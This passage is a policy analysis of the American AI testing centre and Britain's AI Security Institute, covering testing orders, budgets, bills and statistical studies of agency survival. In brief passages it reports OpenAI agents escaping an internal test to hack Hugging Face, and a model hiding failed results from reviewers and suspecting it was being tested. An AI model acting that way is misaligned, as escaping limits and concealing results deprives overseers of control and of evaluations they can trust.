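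BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, lists two notable differences between the draft order and the signed one. The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30, though some companies had wanted 14. The draft also told the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order made them go through the Commerce Secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, once counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and thought the rest was practically unchanged.

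### What counts as a "covered frontier model"

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a testing system. The system works in three steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination.
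2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

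All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order does not mention the testing centre.

Under this definition, only hacking skill matters. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not be covered. Biden's 2023 order named three dangers in its definition of a powerful model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. It also required companies to report on such models. Trump's order keeps only the cyberattack danger and drops the reporting requirement.

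The definition reflects the alarm of that spring, when people in Washington were talking about Mythos, and it may soon be out of date. By August the White House was worried enough about AI-assisted biological weapons to start rebuilding its biosecurity staff, and by September the news was about agents out of control. The agencies maintain the tests that set the threshold, so they can raise or lower it at any time. This lets the definition keep up with improvements in hacking skill, which a fixed number would not. But the agencies would need a new order to cover a different danger.

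### Two Anthropic models withdrawn

The government soon went further than the order provided for. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw both. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the country now has licensing in practice, which came about within ten days of an order that disclaimed it.

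A testing centre might be expected to inform this kind of decision, but Transformer's account of it is mostly about other people. It cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in at the start, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, but nobody from the centre. The centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline. Fall received a briefing on its abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to let the models return, while another official pushed for terms that suited the industry.

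The test results may have shaped the decision in ways reporters never learned about, and some of the seven may have read them. Still, the dispute seems to have depended on who had influence with the president, and Transformer found the centre only "peripherally involved" in the handling of GPT-5.6 too.

### Fewer public reports

Hsiao (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

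The centre has still published some work since the reported ban, although the Associated Press describes it as having stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported ban. The incident guidance and the draft on uplift followed in the autumn. Either the ban exempts Chinese models or the administration relaxed it. The government's assessments of the strongest American models, which most people use, are no longer published.

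Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help people who want to use it that way, but this does not explain why the testing system itself is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. In early November the administration refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit group that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The centre is supposed to have a role in the framework, and Transformer had heard that the role would be "crucial", but nobody outside government can check this.

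### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House has been involved since about the month it removed Burns.

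By November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement leaves no order or memo for outsiders to read, so its extent is hard to judge.

The White House blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and the events of June make that plausible. The centre's test results had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department to reach people who were already arguing in the president's office. Moving the testers closer to the White House might get officials there to listen to them, and some supporters think it could also bring more money. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI. A testing office without support from the people now running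 AI policy could easily be overlooked.

Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the AI companies, or whichever company is currently in favour. The firing of Burns gives them some grounds. It showed the centre's staff that a connection with a company out of favour could end a career there in four days, and testers may now hesitate before writing an unwelcome report. Publication used to be a partial safeguard because outside experts could spot findings that looked wrong, but findings on American models now mostly go unpublished.

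The critics' argument seems stronger, mainly because of the order of events. Working closely with the White House would carry less risk if the centre had a permanent director and published its results. Closeness to the president also did not keep the White House pandemic office staffed. If the three senior officials leave for the White House, they could lose their jobs there just as easily, and the centre would have to replace them.

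### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the centre's 2026 budget differ because only some include a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, which is the figure the Associated Press uses. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covers two years, so it adds about $5 million a year and brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

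The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at eight times the American centre's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because they are based on different figures for the American budget, but both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million.

The loan matters for the next few years because the money will run out. Unless Congress raises its contribution to the centre, its funding will fall back to $10 million, the amount it started with in 2024, when there were fewer models to test and those models were much less capable.

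### Narrowed, sidelined or both

Unlike the pandemic office, the centre has money, staff and a steady flow of work. Two sources who know its current role told Transformer that testing goes on as it always has. Its engineers, who include Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment research at OpenAI, are reputed to be among the best technical people in Washington. Of the outcomes in this report, mission drift by narrowing only partly fits the centre's written purpose since 2025, because it gained work on foreign models as it dropped other subjects.

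Loss of influence is the better description of 2026, although the institute had little power over companies in 2024 either. That drew little attention at the time because the government was not deciding which models could be released. In 2026 it started to make those decisions, and gave the formal role to the NSA and the informal one to the president's advisers. This is layering in Galvin and Hacker's terms, because the centre kept its old job while the government gave a more important one to others.

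The evidence for this is limited, and comes largely from anonymous officials and from the absence of the centre's name in public documents. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British institute found in their latest models, but none that the American centre found. The centre may have found less, or it may have asked the companies not to disclose its findings.

### Bills to put the centre into law

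The centre has something the pandemic office lacked, which is support from the people it deals with. OpenAI has asked for more money and backing for it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the main terms:

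- a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation;
- permission for Congress to spend $20 million a year on it from 2027 to 2032;
- a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it can hire.

Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which kept the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. The $20 million would be a third more than the $15 million the centre has this year, but later spending bills would still have to provide it.

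The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more authority. Some members of the committee have talked about moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business, which can conflict with testing companies' products. The bill would not require any company to submit a model.

A second proposal, the Great American AI Act, goes further. Obernolte drafted it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they have published it only for discussion. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and supervise independent auditors of AI models. The leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override many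 state AI laws, a provision that lost it the support of most Democrats.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a rival bill in September 2025 that would make testing of advanced systems mandatory and give the work to the Energy Department. If it passed, the centre would be left with voluntary testing.

The full House had not yet voted on Obernolte's bill, which the committee approved in June. Like the terrorism insurance bill, it will lapse unless both chambers pass it by early January. Democrats will then control Congress, so a new version of the Great American AI Act would probably need a much narrower section on state laws.

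## The British AI Security Institute since 2023

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in the same week as the American one. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small expert team that the government had set up earlier in 2023 to study the most capable models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute that November, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the world's first state-sponsored body working on the safety of advanced AI. It mainly tests new models for harmful abilities, before and after release.

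The institute was created without legislation and has never been able to compel a company to do anything. At Bletchley, developers agreed to submit new models to it. According to Wired-Gov, by 2024 a Commons committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that failed to do so.

### From safety to security

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the Commons science committee.

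| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Tested | Tested, as the main focus |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Part of general work on misuse | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Part of its work on harms to society | Dropped |
| Loss of human control over AI | Researched | Researched |

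Kyle justified the new focus by saying that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that people would not embrace AI unless the government dealt with its worst risks. He also said the focus matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no evidence for this. He said his department was already handling bias through other schemes, including a fund for projects that reduce discrimination by AI systems.

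Those schemes did not settle the matter. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described AI tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but nobody coordinates their work. But a laboratory that tests the newest models from a handful of companies may not be the right body to check the software that prisons use.

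The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would give AI systems a "clean chit" before they were fit for military use. She wanted the testers kept separate from industry partnerships.

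The institute's later work doesn't support the fear that its checks would be superficial, since its directors have told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe. But Khlaaf was right that the institute would depend on industry, because it still tests models only when the companies agree.

The change of name narrowed the AI Security Institute's official remit more than its research, which still covered loss of control. Kyle had asked for this work to continue, writing that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In June it released a test based on how real users check whether they are talking to an AI, a subject that has little to do with weapons or crime.

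### Influence without legal powers

The institute depends on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the leading companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic on Claude Mythos. Companies get expert testing and some goodwill in return, much as they do from the American centre. They also risk little by cooperating, because the institute cannot fine them or block a release.

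The institute has also been unusually close to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, so she could take its findings directly to him. She then became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had earlier advised Sunak on AI.

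The Institute also works with the security services. Kyle's letter lists the defence laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects the country's computer networks. These partners need to know what the newest models can do, whether or not the public is paying attention.

The institute's work depends on good staff. It hires from AI companies and universities, and adds a technical allowance to the civil service salary to compete for them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", a figure that leaves out its other staff.

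The institute's funding has grown as well. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI spending in October, and *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) puts the institute's share at £120 million. Budget packages often cover several years, so this may not be an annual figure. Comparisons with the American centre's budget imply about $80 million to $90 million a year.

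### The limits of goodwill

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, and did not deny the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, who did not deny the report either, said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

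Access seems to have improved within weeks. On 12 October the government said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Four months earlier, the American government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If American officials can decide which models leave the country, an agreement between the institute and a company may not be enough to secure access.

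In July, the Commons business committee asked the institute for a meeting. It waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The institute gave evidence on 13 October. The delay was a small failing, but a body without a statute has no legal duty to report to Parliament, so MPs depend on its willingness to appear.

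In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, then asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

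In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made the fullest case for new law. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Under a voluntary system, nobody can guarantee that it will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The committee listed ten gaps, among them:

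- no legal power to gain access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on how companies use models internally before release;
- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or stop a release.

The campaign group ControlAI goes further and wants the institute to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. A legal right of access would have helped in September, but it has limits. The committee noted that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Britain could penalise such a firm for selling an untested model in Britain, but the firm might then delay or cancel the model's British release. Companies might also be less candid with testers who could punish them.

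### A promise of legislation

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. After the election, the Labour government also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing and soon consult on its plans, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*.

The promise then weakened. In March 2025 a technology minister, Feryal Clark, still spoke of legislation and of a consultation "in due course" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan repeated the argument in April 2026 and described the institute's role as building an evidence base (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

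Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator knows what a safe diagnosis looks like. It does not work for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own test, before there was a user to regulate.

Rough found that by mid-October 2026 the government had still not introduced the promised law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After the October hearing, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee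 opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

It is also unclear which department now houses the institute. In late November its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But Narayan now holds posts in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role and answered press questions about Anthropic, so in practice the institute seems to answer to it. Ministers can move the institute easily because no statute assigns it to a department.

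### The measures of autumn 2026

The government did a good deal that autumn without legislating for AI developers. Burnham had already given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced three pieces of work that concern the institute:

- it would plan with the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to;
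- ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses;
- they would consider adding protection against loss of control to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a law on the computer security of essential services.

The October package and the Budget followed. The Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The sum covers much more than the institute.

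In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also proposed four international guardrails:

1. people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
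2. developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
3. independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks;
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham wants other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other governments.

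The second and third guardrails match gaps on the committee's list, but in Britain Burnham has only asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's testing. He did promise to pass the Cyber Bill, which will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will cover data centres. The attack gave the government a reason to strengthen the defences of likely victims, and the bill it already had in hand does that, but there is still no law about the companies that build the models.

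### The letter of 29 November

Burnham based much of his statement on a letter he had received the day before from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He read out two passages, which appear in the transcript by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. In the second, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

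The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The shorter doubling time raises the yearly increase from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The tests cover a narrow set of tasks, so the trend may not hold for every kind of attack.

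In another part of the letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. At Anthropic, AI led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 percent of runs it showed signs of suspecting it was being tested.

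The last figure matters most for the institute. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The directors were telling the prime minister that testing, the method their institute was built on, may become less reliable just as the government relies on it more. An agency that cared only about protecting itself, as Downs expected of bureaus, would have little reason to volunteer this. But a warning this serious is also a strong argument for more money.

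### Two institutes with different fates

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| "Safety" leaves the name | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Subjects dropped | Bias, freedom of speech | Bias and other wider harms |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department decision |
| Money | Roughly $80–90 million a year | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan |
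| Leadership in 2026 | Senior adviser left full-time work, directors in place | One director removed after four days, another resigned |
| Findings on leading American models | Some published | Mostly unpublished since June |
| Access to the head of government | Directors write to the prime minister, who publishes the letter | Little visible part in the decisions of June |

The two bodies began in the same week with similar tasks. Both lacked a statute, and both dropped "safety" from their names within a few months of each other, so neither fact can explain why their fortunes diverged. Funding explains part of the difference. Britain spent far more from the start, which let its institute hire enough people to be useful to both companies and ministers.

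Politics probably explains more. In Britain the Labour government treated a Conservative prime minister's creation as its own, and Burnham credited Sunak with founding a "global asset". In Washington the centre had to survive under a president who had revoked the order behind it, and it then became caught up in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The stakes were also lower in London. Test results in Washington can feed into a decision to take a product off the market, which gives companies and officials a reason to fight over who controls the testers. The British government has no such power, so a bad result does a company much less harm.

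That also means the institute can influence what Burnham says about AI but cannot make a company in San Francisco wait. It could lose even that influence, since a future prime minister could cut its budget or replace its directors without asking Parliament. The American centre may end up better protected, because a House committee has voted unanimously to write it into law, while the British government has yet to introduce the bill it promised in 2024.

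## The cases compared, with statistical studies of agency survival

The British AI Security Institute has grown without a statute, while the White House pandemic office lost its staff even though it had one. The first table compares the conditions each body or programme worked under, to make such contrasts easier to judge. "Steady work" means work that keeps arriving without a new crisis.

| Body or programme | Founding threat | Legal basis | Money | Steady work? |
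|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Attacks on airliners | 2001 law | Annual budget, passenger fee | Yes, passengers every day |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Collapse of a large financial company | 2010 law | Fees on large banking groups | Monitoring yes, designations no |
| Committee on Foreign Investment | Political motives behind foreign purchases | President's decision in 1975, law since 2007 | Annual budget, filing fees | Yes, since 1988 |
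| White House pandemic office | Pandemics | 2022 law | Annual budget | No, little between outbreaks |
| Civil defence, later FEMA | Soviet nuclear attack | 1950 law, repealed in 1994 | Annual budget | Not for attacks, yes for storms and floods |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | Failed savings and loans | 1989 law with an end date | Sums voted by Congress | Yes, but finite |
| Special inspector general for pandemic loans | Fraud in two loan programmes | 2020 law with an end date | Sums voted by Congress | Yes, but finite |
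| Pandemic accountability committee | Fraud in pandemic spending | 2020 law with an end date | Sums voted by Congress | Yes, requests from other investigators |
| Chemical security programme | Terrorists attacking plants or stealing chemicals | Temporary law | Annual budget | Yes, inspections and name checks |
| Terrorism insurance programme | Insurers refusing to cover terrorism | Temporary law | Treasury pays only after a large attack | No claims, but constant use by insurers |
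| American AI testing centre | Dangerous abilities in AI models | Department's decision | Annual budget, temporary loan | Yes, new models |
| British AI institute | The same | Ministers' decision | Government budget | Yes, new models |

The second table shows who wanted each one, who didn't, and what happened.

| Body or programme | Outside supporters | Outside opponents | The body | The purpose |
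|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | Airports, screeners' union | Advocates of private screening | Persists | Kept, with drift at the edges |
| Stability council | Few | Insurers, fund managers | Persists | Strongest power unused since 2014 |
| Foreign investment committee | Companies seeking clearance, Congress | Few | Has grown | Widened |
| Pandemic office | Few | None organised | Withered | Scattered among other offices |
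| Civil defence, later FEMA | States and cities | Advocates of shifting costs to states | Persists through successors | Replaced by disaster relief |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | Few | Critics of its sales | Closed a year early | Nearly completed |
| Special inspector general | One senator's bills | None organised | Closed on its end date | Some cases passed on, others dropped |
| Accountability committee | Other watchdogs | Some House members | Extended to 2034 | Widened beyond the pandemic |
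| Chemical programme | Trade groups, nearly all the House | One senator | Lapsed in 2023 | Reduced to voluntary advice |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers, banks, property owners | Few | Renewed four times | Kept, on less generous terms |
| American AI centre | AI companies, campaign groups | Some officials in the administration | Persists under a third name | Testing continues, influence has shrunk |
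| British AI institute | Prime ministers, some companies | Few | Has grown | Mostly kept, without bias and free speech |

Nine of the twelve still exist, but the only person known to work at the pandemic office is now running another agency, the stability council has not designated a company for twelve years, and FEMA does a different job from the one Congress gave civil defence officials in 1950. The Resolution Trust Corporation, by contrast, closed because it had almost finished its work.

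### From two percentages to yearly risks

Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that about 85 percent of the earlier group had survived. Lewis followed 426 agencies that the American government created between 1946 and 1997. He used the government's directory, the *United States Government Manual*, and left out advisory, research and multilateral bodies. He reports that 62 percent had ended, but his counts, 251 out of 426, come to 59 percent.

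These percentages cover very different lengths of time. Kaufman's agencies had fifty years to fail, while an agency created in 1990 had seven years before Lewis stopped counting. A yearly risk allows for this difference. It is the share of agencies that ended, divided by the average number of years the researcher observed each one.

In Kaufman's study, 85 of every 100 agencies that existed in 1923 lasted all fifty years, which makes 4,250 agency-years. If the other 15 lasted half the period on average, they add 375. The average exposure is then about 46 years, and 15 endings in 4,625 agency-years is a risk of about 0.3 percent a year. Lewis recorded 6,550 agency-years, an average of 15.4 per agency. Dividing the 59 percent of agencies that ended by 15.4 gives a risk of 3.8 percent a year, about twelve times Kaufman's figure.

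If those risks stayed constant, 97 percent of Kaufman's agencies and 68 percent of Lewis's would survive ten years. After fifty years, 85 percent of Kaufman's and 14 percent of Lewis's would remain.

The same calculation works for three later studies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed Lewis's data without the agencies meant to be temporary. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when he launched the New Deal in response to the Great Depression. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) covered agencies that the Manual listed as independent at some point between 1935 and 2011.

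| Study | Bodies | Share ended | Average years observed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Agencies in executive departments in 1923 | 15% | 46 (assumed) | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97 | 59% | 15.4 | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of these, temporary ones removed | 57% | 15.8 | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36 | 75% | 29.4 | 2.5% |
| Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues | 142 independent agencies | 52% | 35.9 | 1.5% |

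The choice of population explains much more of the gap than temporary agencies do, since removing temporary agencies barely changes Lewis's figure. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, many of which had survived their riskiest years, and he missed any agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. He also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be more likely to survive than others.

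Boin and colleagues list the dates of all 63 New Deal bodies, so we can test how much the starting point matters in their case. A study that copied Kaufman's method and started at the end of 1957 would include only the 22 bodies that still existed, six of which ended over the next fifty years. That is 27 percent, compared with 75 percent of all 63. With the same definition of an ending, the yearly risk falls from 2.5 percent to about 0.6 percent. If Lewis's risk fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.9 percent, still three times Kaufman's.

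Part of the remaining difference comes from how termination is defined. Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency that had changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. In 1974, after heavy criticism of the Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated trading in farm futures, Congress replaced it with a new commission and moved the staff there. An agency like that has died by Lewis's definition, but probably not by Kaufman's.

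Kuipers and colleagues ranked twelve studies by whether their definitions lean towards stability or discontinuity. At the stable end, a study of Irish state agencies found that 37 percent had ended, or 0.4 percent a year. At the other end, a British study found 72 percent, or 3.1 percent a year. The studies cover different countries and periods, so the gap can't be attributed to definitions alone. The yearly figures are also too low, because Kuipers and colleagues divided by the length of each study and not by the time each agency existed. Their method gives 1.2 percent a year for Lewis's agencies.

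These studies don't estimate how often the government stops doing an agency's work altogether. In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) points out that when an agency ends, its functions almost always pass to new or existing agencies. The risk that the work stops must therefore be a good deal lower than 3.8 percent a year.

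Withering is also missing from the statistics, because Carpenter and Lewis chose not to count agencies as dead when budget cuts had made them "effectively dead". They did so partly because they thought such cases rare and partly because cuts often come shortly before abolition. The pandemic office, which they would have counted as alive for more than a year while nobody worked there, weakens the first reason.

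### The agencies nobody remembers

Like Kaufman's list, the twelve cases are not a random sample, and the problem is probably worse here. Most are prominent American bodies with extensive records. Their wide range of outcomes makes them useful for studying how agencies change, but they can't show how often each outcome occurs, so "nine of twelve" is not a survival rate.

Defunct agencies are also easy to overlook. Anyone listing New Deal agencies from memory would probably start with the Social Security Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Tennessee Valley Authority, all of which survive. A few defunct ones, such as the Works Progress Administration, are famous too, but hardly anyone remembers the Textile Labor Relations Board or the Electric Home and Farm Authority. Lewis makes the same point about older bodies such as the US Railroad Administration.

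The Renegotiation Board, a forgotten emergency body, complicates the lessons of the other cases. It recovered excess profits from defence contractors after the government had spent quickly to arm itself for the Korean War. According to Libgober's *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (2020), the board returned about $1 billion between 1951 and 1977, at a cost of about $100 million.

By the 1970s the board was short of staff, had a backlog of $152 billion in unexamined sales, and spent most of its effort on smaller contractors. One member, Goodwin Chase, wrote dissents that drew Congress's attention to these failings. President Carter made him chairman, and recoveries rose. Defence contractors lobbied against the board, its legal authority lapsed in 1976, and its funding stopped in March 1979. The Senate rejected an extension until June by about two to one.

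Libgober thinks a plausible explanation is that the board had begun to work. Contractors were content with a weak board but had reason to organise against a strong one. Its opponents also reasonably argued that the Defense Department by then had thousands of auditors checking contracts in advance, and that reopening prices years later made business less predictable. They said they were only "mothballing" the board until the next war.

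The board had far more work than it could handle, but it still did not survive. The two AI institutes are only three years old, so their survival so far is weak evidence about what will happen to them.

### When agencies are most at risk

Anthony Downs argued that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. According to a rival theory, an agency is safest when it is new and the coalition that created it is still in power, and it becomes more vulnerable as that coalition breaks up.

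Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern. Politicians cannot watch an agency continuously, so they learn about it from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or a visible failure. Abolishing it is expensive and practically irreversible, which gives them a reason to wait for more evidence. The risk of abolition should therefore start near zero, rise as bad news accumulates, and then fall, because an agency that has gone many years without serious trouble looks reliable.

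Their data fit this hump better than a steady fall or a steady rise, even after they allowed for changes of party. The position of the peak is less certain, because they put it five years after an agency's creation in the article's abstract and twelve years after in its conclusion. In one model, the second year is statistically indistinguishable from the fifth. By any of these estimates, the AI institutes are now in or near the years of greatest risk to their survival.

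In the same study, Carpenter and Lewis found that closures were less common when the deficit was large, even though politicians nearly always say that they are closing an agency to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, since the government has to pay off or move staff and often has to set up something else to do the work. They estimated that an agency under persistently large deficits would be at least 15 percentage points more likely to survive for fifty years than one under much healthier budgets.

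This result is less secure than the hump. Governments tend to merge agencies into big new ones when money is available, and each merger ends several old agencies at once. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect of deficits shrank and became statistically insignificant in one of their three models.

Politics has a larger effect. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of termination rises by about 67 percent when the president comes from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubles when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. War more than doubles it, because presidents use wars to rearrange the government, so emergencies end agencies as well as create them.

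### What the New Deal bodies add

The study by Boin and colleagues comes closest to a statistical test of emergency agencies, because all 63 it covers were created in the same crisis, under the same president and with the same party controlling Congress. Most were either short-lived or long-lasting, with nineteen surviving five years or less and twenty surviving at least fifty.

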